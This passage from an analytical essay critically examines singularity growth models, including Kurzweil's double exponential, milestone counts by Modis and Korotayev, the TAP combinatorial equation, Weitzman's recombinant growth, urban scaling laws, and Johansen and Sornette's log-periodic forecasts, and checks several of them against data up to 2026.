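This is an exponential of an exponential, or double exponential, so it has no infinite date. (The essay prints a slower solution, equivalent to exp(Ct²), and Sandberg repeats it. It looks like a slip, since Kurzweil's equations and the formula he fits to the data both give a true double exponential.)

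Sandberg asks why spending should grow on its own, when better technology makes the economy richer. Suppose instead that spending rises with some power of knowledge, so N = bW^m. Then

W′ = c₁c₂b·W^(1+m)

The feedback exponent φ is now 1 + m, and knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive m. If knowledge starts out doubling every year, that date is 14 years away when each doubling raises spending by 7% (m = 0.1), and 144 years away when each doubling raises it by 0.7% (m = 0.01).

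Sandberg writes that any positive feedback would have this effect, which is slightly too strong, because if resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would again be a double exponential. Kurzweil preferred something like the double exponential. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said he could not easily justify an exponent above 1, and he thought infinite information unlikely.

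There is a problem with both versions. Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth-century machines is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies that the growth rate rose 3.4-fold during the century. In the model, that rate is proportional to spending on computing, so it should also have risen just 3.4-fold. Spending must have risen far more, since hardly anyone owned a computing machine in 1900. More money therefore sped up progress much less than in the model. Chipmakers have also needed ever more researchers to sustain Moore's law. Such weak returns would greatly delay a divergence, and could prevent it altogether if each advance also made the next one harder.

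### Hardware in 2025 and 2026

Extending the formula past 2000 gives a forecast that we can now check.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 11 months |

Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for about $2,000, or roughly $1,100 in 2000 dollars. It can do about 100 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or about 3,000 trillion of the very low-precision ones that neural networks can use. Kurzweil's forecast assumes simple neural calculations, so the second figure is the fairer test. That figure is about a sixteenth of what the formula gives for 2025 and matches the formula's value for 2021. The first figure matches the value for about 2016.

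The forecast is four to nine years late after a quarter of a century, which is not bad given how steep the predicted growth was. But the doubling time since 2000 has averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 years, depending on the measure, so it has not shortened as the formula predicts. Computing power per dollar is still growing exponentially, with no clear signs that the growth rate is itself increasing exponentially.

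Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Nvidia lists 208 billion transistors for its 2024 Blackwell processor and 336 billion for its 2026 successor, Rubin. That is a 1.6-fold increase in two years instead of a doubling, so the law has weakened but not ended. So far, graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, have taken the role Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to fill. The seven latest points on an extended version of his chart are Nvidia graphics processors. This supports the idea that a new technology takes over, but not Kurzweil's guess about which one.

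### Where the argument comes to need a machine mind

Kurzweil's singularity requires machine intelligence modelled on the human brain as well as faster chips. He put the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023 and the capacity of all human brains by about 2049. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its design. People would then merge with the machines and become far more intelligent. Kurzweil concedes that people without such enhancement could not think fast enough to keep up with progress. Only the first part of his argument, in which tools improve tools, does not depend on copying the brain.

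Kurzweil never claimed an infinite value either. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, explains that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see. He still makes detailed predictions about life after the singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Kurzweil's view conflicts with those of other schools.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also connects evolution with an AI-driven singularity. Erden compares machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the standard twentieth-century theory of evolution by selection among genetic variants. Biologists have since added to that theory by studying how embryonic development shapes the available variants. Erden thinks AI needs a similar addition, because a neural network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before.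 Kurzweil's loop also depends on preserving earlier results, since each new stage builds on them. But using biology as a source of ideas for designing AI, as Erden does, doesn't show that evolution and technology share one accelerating trend.

### Counting milestones back to the first cells

Researchers have tested for such a trend by counting the major events of the past and measuring the time between them. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists. The sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, and a list supplied by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis sorted the dates into time bins that get wider towards the past and treated each cluster as one milestone. This left 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

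Modis then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving that time therefore doubles the added complexity. Modis inferred complexity from the spacing of the dates and never measured it directly.

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* replotted 27 of these milestones, leaving out the Big Bang. The chart shows the wait until the next event against the time before the present, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil called the trend exponential. But Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, points out that a straight line on such a chart means hyperbolic growth. Andrey Korotayev, who studies large-scale patterns in history, turned each wait into a rate of milestones per year,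 as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done in 2003. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where t is the year. Panov had made a separate list of about twenty turning points, starting with the origin of life, and for these Korotayev found

rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Both rates are close to 2 divided by the years remaining, so milestones come about once per thousand years when the date is 2,000 years away and about once per century when it is 200 years away. The curves account for 99.9% of the variation in their data, while an exponential accounts for only 28% of the variation in Modis's list. The curves also have nearly the same shape and date as von Foerster's population curve.

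Korotayev considers the near-identical dates largely a coincidence, but thinks the shared shape reflects a real law of development. He doesn't expect a singularity. Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the predicted date, and he thinks technological development has begun to slow in the same way. On this reading, technological development shifts from speeding up to slowing down around the late 2020s.

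### Whether the curve comes from history or from the list

Sandberg warns that we have more records of recent times and that recent events seem more dramatic. These biases would make change appear to accelerate even if its true rate were constant. A historian in the year 3000, for example, might treat the transistor and the internet as a single milestone.

One could reply that many of the lists came from specialists with no interest in a singularity, and that population growth, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of events, also accelerated for thousands of years. That is decent evidence of acceleration since farming began, but it doesn't help with the earlier billions of years or with the most recent century, which matters most for dating a singularity. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its calendar format distorts the spacing of events.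 Modis added his own list as a thirteenth, partly to fill this gap.

The lists may also share too much to count as separate evidence. According to Sandberg, Modis later criticised Kurzweil over the independence of the data, among other things. Korotayev answers that Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other and had no sources in common. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. Korotayev says he began to take the lists seriously only when both produced the same curve.

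But the agreement could come from the method. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied the same method to events after the Big Bang and got an even better fit, 99.9996%. Korotayev concedes that any data would produce this fit. Each event in that list comes so much later than the one before that the gap between them almost equals the time from the Big Bang to the later event. The rate is one divided by the gap, so it has to follow a hyperbola.

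The lists for life on Earth are a milder case of the same problem. A list could have one event a billion years before some date, the next 100 million years before it, then 10 million, and so on. Each wait would be 90% of the time remaining, so the list would give a perfect hyperbola no matter what the events were. Modis's widening bins push the milestones towards this kind of spacing. Modis says he chose the bins because of clusters in the data, which may be true, but real acceleration and fading memory would both produce such clusters, and we can't tell from a 99.9% fit which of them did.

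The predicted date is no more certain. Panov's own calculation gave 2004. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko found 1981, and the historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Korotayev's equation for Modis's list also implies about five new milestones between 1995 and the start of 2026, each as important as the internet. Modis's latest list has only one, artificial intelligence. A problem with this kind of evidence is that someone else might count five.

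### The same milestones as half of an S-curve

Modis himself concluded in 2002 that the rate of change had already peaked, around 1990. He plotted complexity against the number of the milestone (1, 2, 3 and so on) instead of its date, and compared an exponential with the slope of a logistic curve, which rises to a peak and then falls. The logistic fitted better, but only mildly, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence ending in a singularity.

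The two curves gave very different forecasts. The exponential predicted waits of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years between milestones after 1995, each less than half the one before. The curve is exponential in the number of milestones, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the waits add up to a singularity in about 2020. The logistic predicted waits of 38, 45 and 69 years. Two decades later, Modis observed in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic put the next milestone at about 2033.

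The exponential clearly failed, but the logistic did not do well either. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) count AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet. The 2026 paper dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast. Both papers use a new list of 14 milestones that begins with the control of fire, and again conclude that complexity is near its peak. The table gives the latest waits between milestones, with forecasts from the 2026 curve.

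| Milestone | Years until the next one |
|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars and aircraft | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 |
| Internet and genome sequencing | 28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 27 (forecast) |
| Bioengineering, nanotechnology and others, about 2050 | 35 (forecast) |

No interval in the list is longer than the one before it. The slowdown appears only in the forecast, so the data so far are consistent with either a coming peak or continued acceleration. Modis reports that the curve explains 98% of the variation, but the last few values, which are thousands of times larger than the earliest, largely determine that figure.

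Modis (2012) also makes a more general argument for a ceiling in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Modis reasons that a trend with a serious impact on society has usually reached at least 7% of its final level, so it can grow at most about fourteenfold from there. This argument depends on knowing the final level. Modis expected transistors per chip to increase less than eightfold from 2012, when Intel's largest new server processor had about 3 billion. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Rubin has more than fifty times as many transistors as that processor.

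## Inventions that combine: growth from the number of possible combinations

Another argument requires only that the number of tools keeps growing, whereas Kurzweil's loop requires each generation of tools to be better than the last. Ten inventions make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting groups of three or more. If a small but fixed share of these combinations is useful, inventions arrive faster as they accumulate. The pace eventually becomes explosive, even without more inventors or cleverer ones.

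The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things that could come next the "adjacent possible". In chemistry, it contains the molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual", as *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes him. In technology, it contains whatever people could make by changing or combining what they already have. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the example of an axe with a handle, which people first made from a stone, a stick and some string about 300,000 years ago. Trains did not enter the adjacent possible until the invention of the steam locomotive. The first passenger trains combined locomotives from the coal mines with carriages designed for horses.

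### The TAP equation

The economist Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two others turned this idea into an equation, named TAP after the "theory of the adjacent possible". It first appeared in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018). With a term for the loss of old inventions, which later papers added, it reads

M_(t+1) = (1 − μ)M_t + Σ α_i · C(M_t, i), summed over i from 1 to M_t

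M_t is the number of different items (tools, goods or ideas) at step t, and μ is the share of them that drops out of use at each step, as horse-drawn buggies did after the car arrived. C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M_t. α_i is the chance that a particular combination of i items produces something new and useful in one step. This chance falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. When i is 1, the combination is a modification of a single item.

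Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, consider the case α_i = α^i with α = 0.01. At each step, a single item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a new one, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a group of three has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. By the binomial theorem, the chances for all the groups that M items can form add up to (1 + α)^M − 1. They start with ten items and no losses, and let new items appear at random at this average rate. The average wait for the next item is 1 divided by the rate, and the waits for all later items add up to a finite time.

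| Items so far | New items per step | Average steps left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 242 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 95 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 47 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 0.005 |

Growing from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 steps, and the rest of the growth takes 47. At first, nearly all new items are modifications of a single existing item, so the total grows by about 1% a step. By the time there are 500 items, only 5 of the 144 new items per step are modifications, and more than half are combinations of five or more items.

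### Losses, and an explosion without warning

Steel and colleagues proved that when old inventions can be lost in their model, the number of items always either explodes or falls to zero. They simulated the model ten times with a loss rate of 1% per step, which exactly cancels the growth from modifications and leaves combinations as the source of net growth. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Either outcome remained possible until a run reached about 100 items.

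Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, found much the same using a model without randomness. In one case that starts with two items, a loss rate above 0.5% a step leads to extinction, while a rate of 0.4999% only postpones the explosion from step 85 to step 686. The loss rate would have to be tuned very precisely to hold technology steady for long.

They also tried a version in which modifications are common and combinations very rare. The number of items then grows at an almost perfectly steady 1% a step for about 210 steps, and explodes soon after reaching 17. Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict when such an explosion would happen, because the curve gives no sign of it beforehand. An S-curve presents the opposite problem, since early data don't show where growth will level off. The lack of warning also makes the theory hard to refute, because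 a century of steady growth is compatible with an explosion next year and with none at all.

### What happens at the infinite date

If time moves in steps, the number of items never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number. Even so, if every combination succeeds, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. In continuous time, the number can reach infinity in a finite time. A new item can be added to any earlier combination or left out of it, so each one at least doubles the number of possible combinations. If all combinations are equally likely to work, each wait for a new item is at most half the one before, so the waits have a finite sum, as the doubling times do in hyperbolic growth.

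Diamond (2026) reports in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* that Kauffman described this halving in a talk as a general property of the process. But the halving depends on large combinations being as likely to succeed as small ones. In the worked example, the tenth new item or so shortens the wait by several per cent, and later items shorten it by only about 1% each. The waits still add up to a finite time, so the explosion still happens, but it builds much more gradually than the halving suggests.

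The divergence is logarithmic. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives this for the case of equal chances, and it also holds in the worked example. Halving the time remaining eventually adds only about 70 items there, whereas it doubles the quantity on the hyperbolic curve with φ = 2. If a step is a year, there are roughly 460 items one year before the infinite date and 1,850 half a minute before it. Almost all the growth would have to happen in the last few seconds, which is too little time to build or test anything.

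The stepwise version goes from 500 items to 644, then to about 1,250, then to 249,000, and then to a number with more than a thousand digits. How the count gets from thousands to billions therefore depends mostly on the step length, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one length over another. The equation explains fairly well why invention might be slow for a long time and then speed up, but it offers almost no believable prediction of what comes after.

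### Weitzman's limit

Twenty years before the TAP equation, the economist Martin Weitzman built a model from the same idea but reached a different conclusion. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. The number of possible ideas explodes here too, but developing each one into something usable takes resources. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding a filament that worked in a light bulb.

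*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on models of this kind, illustrates the limit with numbers. Suppose there are 100 ideas and 1% of pairs yield a good new one. Testing all 4,950 pairs gives 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untried pairs, which give another 61. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million untried pairs, and in the round after that 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the American economy in 2020 would fund 21 million tests a year. From then on, there are more pairs than anyone can afford to test, so extra pairs make no difference.

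A simplified version shows why growth becomes exponential at this point. Let A be the number of useful ideas, each adding y to yearly income. If society spends a share s of that income on tests, each test costs c, and a share v of tests succeeds, then

A′ = (vsy/c)·A

The growth rate, vsy/c, is constant, so the feedback exponent φ is 1. The number of possible combinations no longer appears in the equation.

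The two models differ in how fast the total effort spent trying combinations can grow. In the TAP equation, each group of i items has the same chance of success, α_i, at every step, however many groups there are. Ten items make 210 groups of four and a thousand make 41 billion, so the total effort has to grow as fast as the number of combinations. In Weitzman's model it can grow only as fast as the economy. Weitzman's assumption seems much more realistic for anything people have to build and test, though the two assumptions may have the same effect for early toolmakers, who had few combinations to try. Cortês and her co-authors acknowledge the issue and leave a version limited by the number of inventors to future work.

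Even exponential growth is not guaranteed. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite if combining them becomes easier. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) adds a cost of checking ideas, which rises with the number already known. If it rises fast enough, knowledge stagnates or even shrinks. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) simulates designers who combine a fixed starting set of ideas. Growth stays exponential if they can reuse ideas without limit, but follows an S-curve if the combinations can run out.

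Better ways of choosing what to test would raise v. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) studies AI that predicts which combinations are promising. Such AI could help a lot, but no machine could check every combination, since 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

### More combinations, or better ones

Both models count useful ideas, but a light bulb is useful because it gives better light than a candle, not because it adds another source of light. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore gives each combination of ingredients, or recipe, a random productivity and assumes that people use only the best one. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. In most familiar probability distributions, such as the bell curve, very good results are extremely rare. For the exponential distribution, the best of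 K random draws grows only with the logarithm of K. The logarithm of 2^N is N times a constant, so doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the productivity of the best one.

This makes the counting argument much weaker. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the astronomical number of combinations is enough to keep productivity growing exponentially too, but not to make it explode. Jones optimistically assumes that researchers can evaluate all the recipes their ingredients allow. If every recipe needed its own costly test, as in Weitzman's model, growth would slow down.

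### Tests against output, patents and drugs

The person who ran many of the simulations concedes in ProSocial World's article that nobody can know how many technologies existed at different dates, so the equation can't be tested against those numbers. Koppl and colleagues used world output from AD 1 to 2015 instead. They put M into a standard production function as the level of technology and chose the other values to make the curve fit. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023), a short book that extends this work, concludes that the Industrial Revolution was a combinatorial explosion and was bound to happen sooner or later.

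The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The model takes world population from the historical record, so M only has to explain the rise in output per person, which was between 11-fold and 17-fold. If capital keeps pace with output, the production function turns a sixfold rise in M into a fifteenfold rise in output per person. A world that started with 50 kinds of goods in AD 1 would therefore have about 300 today. Steel and his co-authors put the actual number of tools in the billions. M may be an index of technology, but it can't be a count of goods, and the argument for expecting an explosion depends on M being a count.

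The model's values are largely a matter of choice. The 2018 paper sets the chance of success for i items at P/(6i)², with P about 0.0006, and at zero for more than four items. Output data could never determine P and the 6 separately, because a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other. The paper gives both 50 and 88 as good starting values for M. With the printed values and one-year steps, the number of goods would explode after about 60 years starting from 50, and after about a dozen starting from 88, so the published curves must use longer steps or a different P.

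Diamond, an economist, calls the exercise curve-fitting and objects in particular to the limit of four items, since even a pencil has five main components. The pencil example isn't decisive, because people can make a part from four things and then combine it with a fifth. But the limit does matter, because in the worked example it would cut the number of new items per step from 21,000 to 640 once there are 1,000 items. Diamond also points out that knowledge can grow without adding variety. The assembly line greatly increased output by making identical cars, and the smartphone replaced a separate phone, camera and music player.

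Patents provide a more independent test. A patent's descendants are the later patents that cite it, those that cite them, and so on. Most patents have few descendants and a small number have very many, a pattern known as a power law. For several million American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, the slope of this power law is 1.30, and simulations of the TAP equation gave slopes from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the settings. Since the simulations could have failed to match the patent data, this is some evidence that inventions descend from one another roughly as the theory describes. But the slope doesn't show whether invention is accelerating, and Diamond notes that patent examiners, not inventors, add about 40% of the citations.

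Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, measured combination in patented anti-allergic drugs by breaking each molecule into the standard chemical groups that chemists use. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were new combinations of groups found in earlier drugs, and only 13% introduced a new group. The share of recombinations also rose over time. In the growth model that Teng fitted to these data, turning off recombination cuts growth by 80% at first and eventually stops it. These results agree well with Kauffman's premise, at least for one class of drugs, but the fitted model produces sustained but not explosive growth.

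*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the date and place of innovations throughout human history from Wikipedia. This list could replace world output in a test of the TAP equation, although it probably favours recent inventions, as the lists of milestones did. In the list, innovations per person vary widely even among advanced countries, which have much the same stock of inventions to combine. The chance of success therefore seems to depend on where people are trying, but the equation treats it as a constant. This is a problem for the claim that an industrial revolution needed no special causes.

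## Cities and markets: singularity as an approaching crisis

Inventiveness also varies within countries. Large American cities produce more patents per person than small ones, and their residents earn more. Some researchers have concluded from such figures that a growing city speeds up until it must either transform itself or collapse, and others have made a similar argument about the world economy and stock markets. In both arguments, the singularity is the "complexity disaster" in Sandberg's list of meanings, a crisis caused by growth itself.

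### What happens when a city doubles in size

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe. If X is a city's population and Y is some total for the city, such as all wages paid there, they found that roughly

Y = Y₀X^β

Y₀ is the same for all cities in a country, and the scaling exponent β depends on what Y measures.

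| Quantity | Cities | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331 American | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | 287 American | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages | 361 American | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Housing | 316 American | 1.00 | No change |
| Electrical cable | 380 German | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Petrol stations | 318 American | 0.77 | 15% less |

Infrastructure has an exponent below 1 because people share it. Bettencourt and his co-authors attribute the exponents above 1 for wages, patents and crime to their dependence on contact between people. The pace of life also rises with city size, whereas in animals it falls with body size. Walking speed, for example, increases by about 6% with each doubling of a city's population.

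### The growth equation and its cycles

Suppose a city spends R a year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Its resources Y then equal RX + EX′, which gives

X′ = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources, and the population levels off at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)), much as an animal stops growing. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, a city that starts with a population below (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)) can't cover its maintenance and shrinks. In a city that starts above that size, every newcomer increases the surplus per person, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

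No real city could reach that date, because its resources would run short first. Y₀ would then fall, and the minimum size would rise until it exceeded the city's actual size. The city would then start to collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues think only a major innovation can prevent this, by changing the constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But the city is now larger, and larger cities are closer to divergence, so the next innovation has to come sooner.

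They take E/R to be about 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. With β = 1.1 and Y₀ = R, a city of 1 million is 58 years from divergence, one of 10 million is 45 years away, and one of 100 million is 35. If each cycle began with a city ten times larger than the last, all the intervals would add up to about 260 years. Sandberg notes that the cycles therefore lead to a singularity of their own, which means that innovation can only postpone the crisis.

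These numbers do not describe ordinary cities very well. They imply that a city of 1 million grows by 15% a year. If it grew by 2% a year instead, with the same β and E/R, the divergence would be 250 years away.

The argument for shorter cycles also has a gap. The equation depends only on a city's present size, so a city that grows from 1 million to 10 million with the same constants is still on its original curve. It has 45 years left because 13 of the original 58 have passed. An innovation can postpone the date only by changing the constants, and the theory gives no reason to expect a change that makes the next interval shorter rather than longer.

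The paper's main evidence for the cycles is the population of New York, which went through successively shorter periods of accelerating growth with brief slowdowns between them. The lengths of these periods fit the formula with β = 1.09, but they come from only one city. The paper cites Kurzweil for accelerating waves of technology and Kremer for world population, so that evidence is not independent of the accounts already described.

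*Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, following cities in 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and American cities from 1850 to 2020. Dirk Helbing, a co-author, had also worked on the 2007 paper. The study did not test the growth equation directly, but the equation implies that large cities should grow faster than small ones when β is above 1. This was true in less urbanised countries, where cities of over a million people grew 7.3% faster than the national average. In more urbanised countries they grew only at the average rate. Large cities also lost most of their advantage in the United States and South Korea as those countries urbanised.

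Musso and colleagues suggest possible causes of the decline, including congestion, housing costs and slower migration from the countryside, but do not establish which are responsible. Their definition of a city often leaves out its suburbs, which explains only part of the decline. The equation assumes that a city turns its surplus into more residents, but this no longer seems to happen in rich countries. As with world population, growth stopped accelerating without a collapse.

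### Whether the exponents are real

The case for a singularity requires β to be above 1, and whether it is can depend on how a city's boundaries are drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways, by varying the population density and share of commuters required for an area to count as part of a city. Most quantities, including total income, were close to proportional to population whichever boundaries they used. For patents, β was above 1 among cities of at least 10,000 people, but it could have been exactly 1 among those of at least 50,000. The places with the most patents for their size were ones like Cambridge, rather than the largest cities.

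England and Wales may be unusual because London dominates them. *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years* (Burghardt, Uhl and colleagues, 2024) found that infrastructure exponents in 857 metropolitan areas closely matched the theory from 1900 to 2015, although they varied by region. This supports the theory in general, but infrastructure is the part of the theory in which exponents are below 1 and produce no singularity.

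According to *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities*, which uses data from Sweden, Russia and the United States, the people and firms at the very top account for 36% to 80% of the excess over proportional growth. Most residents of a large city therefore gain less from its size than the exponent suggests.

Another objection is that the exponents come from comparing different cities on the same date, whereas the growth equation follows one city through time. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) found that traffic delays in 101 American cities depended on each city's history as well as its population. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) studied wages in 363 American metropolitan areas. Comparing the areas with one another in 2006 gave an exponent of 1.13, but following each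 one from 1969 to 2015 gave an average exponent of 4 to 5. Marquis and Barthelemy conclude that nobody should use an exponent from comparing cities to infer how a single city grows.

Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues had already replied to earlier versions of this objection in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*. An exponent measured over time can be very large because it includes trends that affect every city. Suppose pay rises by 5% a year everywhere and a city's population grows by 1.5% a year. Even if the true exponent is 1.13, total wages will grow by 6.7% a year, giving a measured exponent of about 4.5. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the two kinds of exponent agree only after researchers remove the national trend. But removing it seems right for this purpose, because the exponent in the growth equation should reflect only the effect of size.

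*Scaling trajectories of cities* (Keuschnigg, 2019) came closest to measuring that effect, by following the wages of 1.12 million Swedish men between 1990 and 2012. After adjustments for economic growth, education, work experience and migration, the exponent for total wages within a city over time was 1.09. Across cities in 2012 it was 1.04. Sweden therefore seems to have modest increasing returns to city size, though the pattern was less reliable in places with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants. The difference between the two exponents matters for forecasting because the date of divergence is very sensitive to β when β is close to 1.

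### A critical date for the world economy

Johansen and Sornette looked for a similar crisis in the world as a whole. They had studied how materials break and how stock markets crash. In some cases, damage or prices accelerate towards a breaking point, with swings that come faster and faster.

Their basic curve is a power law, like von Foerster's, in which the quantity depends on a power of the time left before a critical date. They added swings, each shorter than the last by a constant factor. For world population the factor is about 2.7, so if one peak came 270 years before the critical date, the next would come 100 years before it, then 37, then 14. These swings are called log-periodic because they are evenly spaced when the time remaining is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

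Johansen and Sornette fitted such curves to world population since the year 0, the Dow Jones index of American shares since 1790 (reconstructed before 1896), and the S&P index since 1871. They also examined world output and share indices for Europe, Latin America and other regions. The best fits with swings gave critical dates of 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow. After varying the population data, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years. World output and the regional indices do not provide independent dates, because Johansen and Sornette chose dates between 2040 and 2060 in advance and checked that the data were compatible with them.

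They also showed how growth might diverge without more people. Let A be technology and K capital, and suppose that

A′ = bA^θK^m

while capital accumulates from savings. Both then become infinite at a finite date if θ + m is above 1. With θ = 0.6, technology could not diverge alone, but it would with the help of capital if m were also 0.6.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they interpreted the peak as the start of the change of regime, because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years in their data. Their analogy is a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. They also argued that another innovation of the usual kind could not prevent the change, since innovation drives the acceleration. The new regime might be a severe recession in a damaged environment, or a society that values knowledge above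 material wealth. Settling other planets might instead restart growth and lead to another singularity centuries later.

### How well the curves have held up

Johansen and Sornette fitted the population curve, which has seven adjustable parameters, to only 15 to 19 data points. In its favour, adding the swings reduced the typical error almost fourfold, and removing the earliest points hardly changed the date, though removing the latest points changed it much more.

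| Population data up to | Critical date | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 63 |

With nearly thirty more years of data, the predicted singularity was about as far away as before. Five fits to the Dow were acceptable, with singularity dates of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The typical errors of the best two differed by less than 0.01%, but their dates were seven years apart.

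This is a general weakness of such curves. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed that changing the critical date has very little effect on how well the curves fit, and argued that the usual margins of error are probably too narrow. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) finds that the method gives accurate early warnings in simulated networks whose failures follow this pattern. It also finds that the curves can fit very well when the pattern is absent, so it recommends checking that the data contain clearly visible swings. The population record covers only about three and a half swings, with roughly five data points for each.

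The published population curve gives about 14 billion people for 2026, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion. This gap does not refute the theory, because Johansen and Sornette count the slowdown as part of the transition. They would also have taken continued acceleration as support, so population is a poor test of the theory.

The stock market is a better test. Johansen and Sornette's preferred curve put the Dow at 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and at 100,000 in 2026, though they warned readers not to take the extrapolation too seriously. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports a close of 50,935 on 1 December 2026. The record close when Morningstar published *DJIA Falls 0.36% to 52297.09* (2026) was 54,349, set in August. The Dow reached the earlier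 levels only a few years late, but the forecast for 2026 is too high by a factor of about two.

The curve for the S&P, which has no swings and a critical date of 2067, did far worse. With its published values, it predicts that the index should now be around one million, but on 1 December the index stood at 7,404. Shares have risen a great deal since 1999, but not at the ever-increasing rate the curves require.

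## Machines that make machines: self-replicating factories and molecular manufacturing

Cities, markets and research all depend on people, who can't be manufactured as machines can. If machines could make everything production requires, including more machines, output could double as fast as the machines could copy themselves. On this view, the world would change beyond recognition even if no machine thought like a person.

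### Von Neumann's machine

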